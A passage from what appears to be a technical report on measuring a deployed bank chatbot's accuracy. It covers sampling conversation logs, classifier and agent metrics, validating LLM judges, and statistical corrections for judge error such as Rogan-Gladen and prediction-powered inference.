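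Complaints are still worth reading as leads. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares revised answers that a model wrote with and without the user's feedback. The revisions with feedback fixed the fault significantly more often. But when only the feedback had made the fix possible, LLM judges frequently preferred the inferior version, which is a good reason to have a person read the complaints.

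### Sampling a small group

Suppose the assistant gets 97% of its English answers right and 80% of its Spanish ones. If 2% of its answers are in Spanish and the rest are in English, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 80% = 96.7%, which is comfortably above the target even though one in five Spanish answers is wrong.

A simple random sample of 1,000 answers would include about 20 in Spanish and could easily miss this, because reviewers would find at least 18 of those 20 correct about 21% of the time. Stratified sampling fixes the number of answers from each stratum in advance. The bank could randomly draw 700 of the month's 98,000 English answers and 300 of the 2,000 Spanish ones.

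Say reviewers mark 679 of the English answers and 240 of the Spanish ones as correct. Simply adding them up gives 919 out of 1,000, or 91.9%, which is too low because Spanish makes up 30% of the sample and only 2% of the traffic. The weighted estimator restores the true proportions:

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the two languages' shares of all traffic, and p̂₁ and p̂₂ are their shares of correct answers in the sample. The result is 96.7%. Its standard error is:

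√( W₁² p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + W₂² p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂ )

With n₁ = 700 and n₂ = 300, this comes to 0.63 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.57 points for a simple random sample of 1,000, but the standard error of the Spanish figure falls from about 8.9 points to 2.3. The overall claim passes because the one-sided lower bound for overall accuracy is 95.6%, but the claim for Spanish clearly fails because its upper bound is about 84%.

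The right split depends on what the bank wants to know. If only the overall figure mattered, the most precise design would assign about 46 of the 1,000 reviews to Spanish. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains how stratifying can make an overall estimate more precise. Part of the variance in a simple random sample comes from differences between the strata's averages, and stratified sampling removes that part. At the bank, that part is under 2% of the variance, so the reason to stratify by language is to get a separate result for Spanish.

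Strata can help much more when evaluators are looking for something rare. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a text classifier for notes from meetings with firms. Most of the notes do not concern wages. In a simulation repeated 1,000 times, drawing 60 cases from each of ten strata and reweighting them gave a variance of recall (the share of relevant cases found) almost three times smaller than random sampling. The bank could use the same approach for flagged answers by making them a separate stratum and also sampling the unflagged ones.

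When the chance of selection differs from answer to answer, evaluators can use a more general formula, the Hájek estimator, which *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes among its methods for estimating failure rates in operation:

p̂ = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

For each sampled answer i, yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and πᵢ is its probability of being sampled. In the bank's sample, each English answer represents 140 answers and each Spanish answer represents about 6.7, and the formula again gives 96.7%.

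The formula also helps if the bank draws conversations at random and reads one answer from each, so that linked errors do not count several times. An answer in a ten-answer conversation is then a tenth as likely to be read as the only answer in a conversation, so it must count ten times as much. Ignoring this could make the assistant look better than it is, because conversations may run longer when something goes wrong. In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones.

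Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being sampled. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a method for testing models with fewer resources, keeps every illicit case in its data and samples the benign ones, but still gives every nonempty stratum some chance of selection. If the bank's software skips conversations with attachments, the estimate covers only conversations without them.

### Late and missing correct answers

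Reviewers cannot score every answer immediately. If the assistant says a replacement card will arrive by Friday, reviewers won't know until Friday whether that was right. If it tells a customer that a loan application would probably fail, the customer may never apply, and reviewers won't find out whether the bank would have approved the loan. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that correct labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable.

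The bank should therefore fix a waiting period in advance and report how many answers remain unsettled when it ends. Suppose reviewers can settle 900 of 1,000 sampled answers and mark 873 of them, or 97%, as correct. Accuracy in the full sample could be anywhere from 87.3%, if all the unsettled answers are wrong, to 97.3%, if they are all right. Reporting 97% assumes that the unsettled answers are correct as often as the settled ones, which is doubtful if they are harder. Even if only 3% were unsettled, accuracy could be as low as 94.1%, which is below the target before allowing for sampling error.

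Staff corrections fill some of the gaps at no extra cost. But employees tend to step in when a question is difficult or a customer is angry, so the corrected cases are no more representative than complaints.

### Privacy and access to the records

Customers type names, account numbers and details of their debts into the assistant. The bank can remove these before review, but if it also removes dates and amounts, reviewers may not be able to tell whether the assistant's answer was right.

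Privacy rules also change what a sample represents. Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allowed their data to be used to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. They note that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

Deletion deadlines can remove the evidence before the correct answer is known. A bank that deletes its logs after 30 days has to draw its sample before then and, where the law allows, keep the sampled answers and their supporting documents for longer. It should also keep the monthly totals for each language, which are needed to recalculate the weights and need not identify anyone.

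The bank holds the conversations, but the provider made the claim and needs examples of failures to repair the assistant. According to papers reviewed by Rao and colleagues, logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. For high-risk systems, Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data over the system's lifetime, including data that deployers may supply, but exempts sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers. Guidance from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), accordingly places the monitoring duty on the provider and expects deployers to report incidents and abnormal behaviour. Like complaints, these reports can reveal a fault but not how often it occurs.

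A contract can close part of the gap by having the bank score a random sample itself and send the provider the totals, with anonymised examples of wrong answers. Or the provider could run its scoring software on the bank's servers and take away only the results. Totals alone are enough to test the claim, but engineers need examples to find the cause of an error.

An outside assessor without access to either company's logs has fewer options. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates were accurate enough to pick the better of two models 64% of the time. General chats like these would be an even poorer substitute for questions about one bank's fees.

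## Scoring the quality of outputs

Once reviewers have drawn a random sample with its supporting records, they need rules for scoring each output. The right rules depend on what the system produces. The bank's assistant sorts messages into categories, writes answers, and sometimes carries out tasks such as ordering a card, and each kind of output needs its own metrics.

### Classifiers

A classifier assigns each input to a category. Suppose the assistant uses one to spot messages that report a stolen card, so that staff can block the card at once. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 report a theft. The classifier flags 120 messages, 80 of them correctly.

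| Metric | Formula | Stolen-card classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels / all messages | (80 + 9,860) / 10,000 = 99.4% |
| Precision | Correct flags / all flags | 80 / 120 = 67% |
| Recall | Correct flags / all theft reports | 80 / 100 = 80% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99%. Low precision wastes staff time, and low recall leaves stolen cards active. Engineers can usually raise one and lower the other by changing how readily the classifier flags a message, so a performance claim should include both.

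Many classifiers also give a probability with each label. They are well calibrated if the probabilities match what happens: of the messages rated 90% likely to report a theft, about 90% should do so. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which groups messages by stated probability and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |stated probability − actual share|

Here n_b is the number of messages in a group and N is the total. If the 120 flagged messages had an average stated probability of 90%, the gap for that group is 23 percentage points, because only 67% reported a theft. If the other 9,880 averaged 0.2%, their gap is almost zero. The overall error is then 0.3 percentage points, because so few messages are in the badly calibrated group. The bank should therefore also check each group's gap.

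### Generated text

An answer in free text can be right or wrong in several ways at once.

| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct answers / all answers in scope | 960 / 1,000 = 96% |
| Supported statements | Statements the source supports / all statements | 3 / 4 = 75% |
| Completeness | Required facts given / all required facts | 2 / 3 = 67% |
| Wrongful refusal | Refusals of questions it should answer / all such questions | 18 / 900 = 2% |
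| Format validity | Outputs in the required format / all outputs | 995 / 1,000 = 99.5% |

An answer can be fully supported by the retrieved passages and still be wrong, for example when the assistant quotes an outdated fee table. Reviewers should therefore check support against the passages the assistant retrieved, and correctness against the documents in force on the day of the answer.

Each metric is also easy to satisfy on its own. An assistant that writes one well-supported sentence scores 100% on support but poorly on completeness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pairs checks that sources support the claims with checks that the answer covers the key facts. An assistant that never refuses has no wrongful refusals, but it will answer investment questions that the bank wants it to decline. The guide recommends testing both cases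 where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't.

Evaluators have to decide whether a partly correct answer earns partial credit. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria that lawyers considered necessary for a correct answer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points, but it both met every criterion and cited valid sources on only 42.9% of the questions.

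Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several components, since a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps engineers see progress. The provider, however, is making a claim about the share of answers that are correct, so an answer with a wrong fee should not count as 80% of a correct one.

### Agents that carry out tasks

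An agent takes actions in other software, such as ordering a replacement bank card. Its basic metric is task success, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Evaluators should check the bank's records for the order, because the agent's message that a card is on its way does not prove that the order was placed.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. On the 25 tasks where a user gave no further instructions, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 of 800 attempts, but left required actions undone in 173 of those 574. In one task, the models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts.

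Scoring should cover both the accuracy of the records and what the customer is told. For a simulated banking assistant, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counts a case as successful only if the assistant achieved the right outcome and told the customer every required fact.

An agent that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next. Evaluators can measure this with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is:

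pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. An agent that orders the card correctly in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Evaluators average the result over all tasks. They need a test copy of the bank's systems to repeat each task, because a live customer supplies only one attempt.

On Bank-World's tasks without further instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 55% of attempts and completed 32% of tasks on all eight attempts. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, including five of the 25 that it failed every time. If it had had the same 55% chance of success on every task, it would have completed fewer than 1% of them on all eight attempts. Two agents with similar success rates can also differ greatly in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 42% of attempts and Gemini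 4 Argon in 38.5%, but Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini completed none.

Better document search would fix only some of these failures. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-support agents with about 700 bank documents and scored them by the final state of the database. The best agent succeeded on 25.5% of tasks in a single attempt, and none succeeded four times in a row on more than 13.4% of tasks. Even when agents were given the documents they needed, the best single-attempt score rose only to 39.7%. The models tested date from early 2026 or before.

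### Code, people and LLM judges

Three kinds of grader can apply these metrics. Code can check whether an output has the required format, whether a quoted fee equals the one in the table, and whether a card order exists. Code checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer that the programmer did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic's staff fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%.

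People can recognise a correct answer in any wording. They work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a pass. But they are slow. At three minutes an answer, 1,000 answers take 50 hours. They also disagree. In a trial by Drozdov and colleagues, lawyers applying the same criteria to the same responses agreed on 83.4% of verdicts. Anthropic suggests testing a task's wording by asking whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict.

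LLM judges can apply a rubric to far more free text than people can, but evaluators must first check the judges' verdicts against human ones. In a guide that reflects its own practice, Anthropic advises giving each judge a single criterion and allowing it to return "Unknown", so that it does not invent a verdict when it lacks information. The guide reports no controlled comparison of these methods.

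### One answer, from rubric to score

A customer asks the bank's assistant what it will cost to withdraw $200 with a debit card in Mexico. The assistant replies that the bank will charge $6, because its fee is 3% with a $5 minimum, and that the daily limit abroad is $500. The fee matches the bank's documents, but the limit in them is $400. The assistant also left out their note that the cash machine's operator may add its own charge.

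| Criterion | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer links to the fee table | Code | Pass |
| The fee matches the table in force that day | Code | Pass |
| The answer addresses the question | LLM judge | Pass |
| The bank's documents support every statement | LLM judge | Fail (3 of 4) |
| The answer mentions the operator's charge | LLM judge | Fail |

With equal weights and partial credit, the answer would score 60%. Under the bank's requirement, it scores zero because the limit it states contradicts the documents. If the limit had been right, the score would have depended on whether leaving out the operator's charge counts as an error under the rubric.

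A person checks the judge by scoring the same answer with the same rubric. They should score it before seeing the judge's verdicts, which may incline them to agree.

### When 95% agreement detects no failure

A judge can agree with people most of the time without detecting any failures. Suppose people mark 950 of 1,000 answers as good and 50 as bad. A judge that passes every answer agrees with them 95% of the time.

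Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, pₑ, is what the raters would reach if each kept the same number of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that passes everything, pₑ = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is 0.

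A judge that catches 40 of the 50 bad answers and wrongly fails 40 good ones also agrees with people 95% of the time. It passes 92% of all answers, so pₑ = 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878, and kappa is 0.59.

This happens with strong models too. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether explanations written by other models accurately described the accompanying code. It agreed with an author's labels in 102 of 105 cases, but kappa was 0 because it passed every explanation, including the three inaccurate ones.

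Three bad outputs are too few to show that the judge is unreliable. A judge that catches half of all bad outputs would miss all three about one time in eight, and on a separate set of 45 harder cases the same judge reached a kappa of 0.65 on the same criterion. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by including more bad outputs than a random sample would contain. They should also report the share of bad outputs the judge caught, because kappa combines missed failures and false alarms in one number.

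### GOVLLM: small judges and disputed verdicts

Regulatory criteria are often harder to judge than a card fee. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, open-source software that scores an LLM's outputs against such criteria while the LLM is in use. GOVLLM runs on the organisation's own computers, so Dussert tested four small models as judges on a laptop. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

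The test had 49 labelled cases on five criteria: transparency, human oversight, data privacy, non-manipulation, and resistance to prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. For each case, the judges answered four yes-or-no questions, and Dussert repeated the test with the questions in three different orders.

Agreement with the labels, averaged over the three orders, ranged from 51.5% for Mistral 7B to 69.1% for Phi-4-mini. Random guessing would reach about 50%. Changing the order lowered agreement by 25 percentage points, or ten of 40 answers, for Phi-4-mini on data privacy and for Gemma 3 4B on transparency. Some scores rose, and no judge's overall agreement fell by more than about 11 points.

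Each criterion has only nine or ten cases, so Dussert puts the uncertainty at 15 to 30 points in either direction, and experts have yet to validate the labels. The results give good reason not to let these four models score compliance on their own, but they are too imprecise to rank the models, which are also far smaller than the leading ones. Dussert also assigned each criterion to the judge that had done best on it, which raised agreement to 72.6%. That gain would probably shrink on new cases, because Dussert used the same cases to choose the judges and to test the choice.

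In GOVLLM, when several judges' scores for an output differ by more than a set amount, the software sends the output to a person instead of averaging the scores. Dussert argues that these disagreements may reveal cases where the rule itself is unclear, but leaves testing this to later work.

It is sensible to have people review the outputs on which judges disagree, since at least one judge must be wrong when two disagree about a clear case. But this works badly if a judge is poor. A judge that guesses at random would disagree with a perfect one on about half of all yes-or-no questions, and reviewers would spend their time on disagreements caused only by guessing.

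LLM judges can also agree with one another and all be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three people on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the people did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The people barely agreed about how comprehensive the answers were, so their average is an unreliable standard. Even so, people should read a random sample of the answers the judges agree on, as with unflagged answers, to catch errors that the judges share.

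### Repeated verdicts and their reasons

An auditor may want to know why a judge passed an answer, and whether it would do so again. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) examined both questions using two simulated human-resources tools, one for writing performance reviews and one for writing career statements. Four models wrote 320 texts from invented employee profiles. Each model then judged every text 90 times against yes-or-no criteria, at the setting meant to minimise random variation, giving 115,200 judgments in total.

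To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the key evidence from each explanation, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped matching items. The score for reasons was the share of runs in the largest group.

On average, the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time, but the reasons they gave varied much more. When they checked the word limit on performance reviews, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of runs. Since a text has one correct word count, roughly four in five explanations must have given the wrong number, even where the verdict was right. For example, a judge that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in the next can correctly pass a text under a 200-word limit both times.

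When the judges had to find specific items, such as project examples, their reasons matched more than 90% of the time. For matters of style, their reasons matched in 35% to 83% of runs. These lower scores are less worrying, because two different phrases can both show that a text is motivating. The study did not check the verdicts against correct answers, so even a reason that repeats every time could be wrong. Its judges, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, are also well behind current models.

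Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything that code can verify, which is sound advice no matter who or what judges the rest. A short program counts words correctly every time and costs almost nothing to run.

The study also shows a weakness of kappa. On one criterion, repeated verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but a version of kappa for several ratings was only 0.52 because nearly all the verdicts were the same. Shergadwala prefers Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996. AC1 is reasonable for measuring whether a judge repeats its verdicts, but it would be a poor choice for comparing a judge with people, because the judge in the earlier example that passes all 1,000 answers would get an AC1 of about 0.95.

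### How well stronger judges do

Larger and newer models are much better judges of correctness. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, including leading models available in April 2026. On 350 items with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a test of which of two responses people preferred, no judge exceeded 0.51. Using a stronger model therefore seems to help more with judging correctness than with judging which response people will prefer.

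The comparison also confirms that a judge can be consistent and still judge badly. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most consistent when it judged the same pairs again, but it favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost equally often. Norman and colleagues recommend showing each pair in both orders, which would expose this fault.

Strong model judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Drozdov and colleagues compared three models' verdicts with the majority verdict of three lawyers on 341 criteria. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.73 for the models against the majority, and 0.64 between pairs of lawyers. The comparison slightly favours the models, because a majority verdict is less erratic than a single lawyer's.

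Their choice of judge shows why the type of error matters. They selected GPT-5.4 because its errors were nearly balanced: it wrongly passed 5.6% of all criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%. But the lawyers had failed only about 32% of the criteria, so GPT-5.4 passed roughly one in six of those it should have failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only about one in eleven, but it wrongly failed more of the criteria the lawyers had passed. Balanced errors suit a ranking of models, but a bank looking for harmful answers might prefer the stricter judge.

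Later models score even higher, although on different material. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of responses from four leading models, with kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. Rupawalla had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same work and found 97% agreement on the tasks without further instructions, with a kappa of 0.86. These last two figures compare the models with each other, not with people, and Rupawalla notes that such agreement cannot establish that a grade is correct.

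None of these studies tested a judge on one bank's fees and card terms, and Norman and colleagues used only English texts. The bank has to test its judge on its own assistant's answers, separately in English and Spanish, and repeat the test whenever the judge's model changes. Even a good judge will make some errors, so the bank has to correct the score for them statistically before comparing it with the 95% threshold.

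## Correcting scores for the errors of automated judges

Suppose the bank's LLM judge passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). The judge that Drozdov and colleagues chose for legal research was only somewhat better.

The judge's raw score, the share of answers it passes, combines correct answers that it rightly passes with wrong answers that it lets through. If θ is the assistant's true accuracy, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the expected raw score is:

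p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

An assistant that is 95% correct therefore scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 87%. Even a perfect assistant scores only 90%, so a bank that compared raw scores with the 95% threshold would reject every assistant.

Judge errors can also make a system's score too high. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that a judge with these same error rates gives too high a raw score whenever true accuracy is below 75%. An assistant that gets half its answers right would score 60%. The raw score also understates changes in accuracy. If accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the score would drop only from 87% to 84%.

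### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for θ gives the true accuracy:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the bank, it gives (0.87 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.57 / 0.60 = 95%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. When J is 0, the raw score can't be corrected because it contains no information about accuracy. The bank's judge has a J of 0.6.

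The bank does not know q₀ and q₁ exactly. It estimates them from a calibration set, answers that both people and the judge have scored. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from both sets of answers in one standard error:

√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ̂² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 85% to 105%, and the bank would cut it off at 100%. The one-sided lower bound is about 87%, far below the 95% the provider has to demonstrate.

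Judging an unlimited number of answers would narrow the interval only from 10.0 points either way to 9.3, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's sensitivity. A judge that passed 90 of 100 correct answers could easily have a true sensitivity of 93%, in which case a raw score of 87% would mean an accuracy of only 90.5%.

Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small calibration sets by adding a few imaginary successes and failures, which gives the bank an interval from 86% to 100%. They simulated this version 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of accuracy, using the same error rates and sample sizes. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

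Splitting the calibration set evenly wastes labels. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best split:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p̂ − 1) × √( (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁) )

For the bank, this means about 41 wrong answers and 159 correct ones, and it narrows the interval from ±10.0 to ±8.2 points.

### Is the judge worth using?

If reviewers read 200 randomly drawn answers and ignored the judge, their estimate would be accurate to within about 3 points, compared with 8 or 10 points when they use 200 labels for calibration. At an error rate of 5%, they would also have to read about 2,000 random answers to find 100 wrong ones for calibration, and with those 2,000 labels they could already estimate the accuracy to within a point without the judge.

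Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than people working alone, assuming that the judge can score unlimited answers. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both need to be about 96% for an assistant that is 95% correct. A judge with less than about 85% on both never does better, whatever the assistant's accuracy. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. None was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another test of preferences. The bank's judge is probably more likely to be good enough, because it scores correctness rather than preferences.

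### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge's average differs from the human average on the calibration set, then subtracts that difference from the raw score:

θ̂ = p̂ − (judge's average on the calibration set − human average on the calibration set)

Suppose reviewers draw another 200 answers at random from the same month. They mark 188 (94%) as correct, while the judge passes 172 (86%) of the same answers. The judge is 8 points too strict on average, so the corrected score is 0.87 − (0.86 − 0.94) = 0.95, or 95%.

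Plain PPI puts full trust in the judge's scores and can add more noise than information. A tuned version, PPI++, gives them a weight λ:

θ̂ = human average + λ × (p̂ − judge's average on the calibration set)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no scores, the best weight depends on how much more likely an answer is to be correct if the judge passed it than if the judge failed it. In the bank's calibration set, 168 of the 172 answers that the judge passed were correct (98%), as were 20 of the 28 it failed (71%). Multiplying the difference, 0.26, by n/(n + m), where m is the size of the calibration set, gives a weight of 0.22. The tuned estimate is then 0.94 + 0.22 × (0.87 − 0.86) = 94.2%, close to the 94% that people found on their own.

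The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to an assistant that answers correctly 95% of the time, with human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers and 1,000 further answers scored only by the automated judge. It shows the half-width of the 95% confidence interval in percentage points.

| Method | Judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity | Judge with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity |
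|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| PPI | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Tuned PPI | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The bank's judge is close to useless here even with the best method. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses this as an effective number of human labels:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

N_lab is the number of human labels, N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. For the bank's judge, ρ² is 0.15, so the 200 labels are worth about 229. The better judge has a ρ² of 0.73, which makes them worth about 511. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The bank could also try improving its judge's prompt, but it would then need fresh calibration answers, because adjusting a judge on the same answers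 used to measure its errors makes those errors look smaller than they are.

### Where the calibration answers come from

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator, while Chen and colleagues prefer tuned PPI. They differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the calibration set.

Chen and colleagues assume that the human-labelled sample is drawn at random from the data being evaluated. They prove that, under this assumption, plain PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, and that tuned PPI does better still. In simulations with 2,000 cases, of which people labelled 1% to 10%, the intervals from tuned PPI were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned PPI intervals.

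They found the same order on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. With about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals spanned 27 to 30 points for tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. This was a hard test for Rogan-Gladen because its formula divides by J, which was only between 0.14 and 0.46. The gap is much smaller with a good judge, as the table shows.

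Lee and colleagues allow the calibration set to contain a different share of correct answers than the answers being evaluated. People often choose such a set to show the judge's mistakes, label it once, and reuse it for months. PPI's estimate can then be badly wrong. Suppose the bank uses its set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The human average is 50% and the judge's is 60%, so the judge looks 10 points too lenient, and PPI returns 0.87 − (0.60 − 0.50) = 77% for an assistant that is 95% correct. Rogan-Gladen still returns 95%, because it measures the judge's errors on correct and wrong answers separately.

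In their simulation of this problem, Lee and colleagues held the assistant's accuracy at 50% and varied accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased, while plain PPI was off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and the set being evaluated, on the grounds that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both.

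Unbiased estimates can still be too noisy to be useful. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge to rank six models on Chatbot Arena. With 10% of the data labelled, the raw scores produced the correct order in 86% of random splits of the data, and the corrected scores in only 46%. With 40% labelled, the corrected scores did better, at 75% against 61%.

For a monthly claim about one assistant, the bank can draw its calibration answers at random from that month's traffic, which makes tuned PPI the better choice. Rogan-Gladen is useful mainly when the bank has to use an older or deliberately balanced set. Such a set is reliable only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

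### When error rates do not carry over

The provider would like to calibrate the judge once and reuse the result for every new version of the assistant. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested such reuse with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, and estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's responses alone.

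In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of that difference, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned PPI, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much harsher on Gemma 3 than on Qwen. Mistral Large, for instance, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Reusing Qwen's error rates for Gemma 3 therefore made the result worse than no correction, and the 95% intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Calibrating the Rogan-Gladen correction separately on each model removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

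Tuned PPI got the sign of the gap right but overestimated its size, and in three of four variants its interval excluded the true value. This may be partly bad luck, because the method relies mostly on the human labels when judges are this weak, and all four variants used the same third of the questions.

Fiedler derives the bias that comes from applying one model's error rates to another:

bias = ( θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀ ) / J

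Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the differences in the judge's sensitivity and specificity between the new model and the one used for calibration, and J is the value for the calibration model. At the bank, a small difference would be enough to pass a failing assistant. Suppose an update changes the assistant's style, and the judge then passes 93% of its correct answers instead of 90%. If the new version is 92% correct, the bias is 0.92 × 0.03 / 0.6 = 4.6 points, and the bank would report 96.6%.

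PPI does not avoid this problem. Fiedler proves that if PPI reuses another model's calibration set and still allows for a difference in accuracy, it becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. But that check can miss a problem. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with both intervals excluding zero.

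High agreement with people does not make comparisons of raw scores reliable either. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a strongly biased judge had a kappa of 0.81, but tests on its raw scores found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

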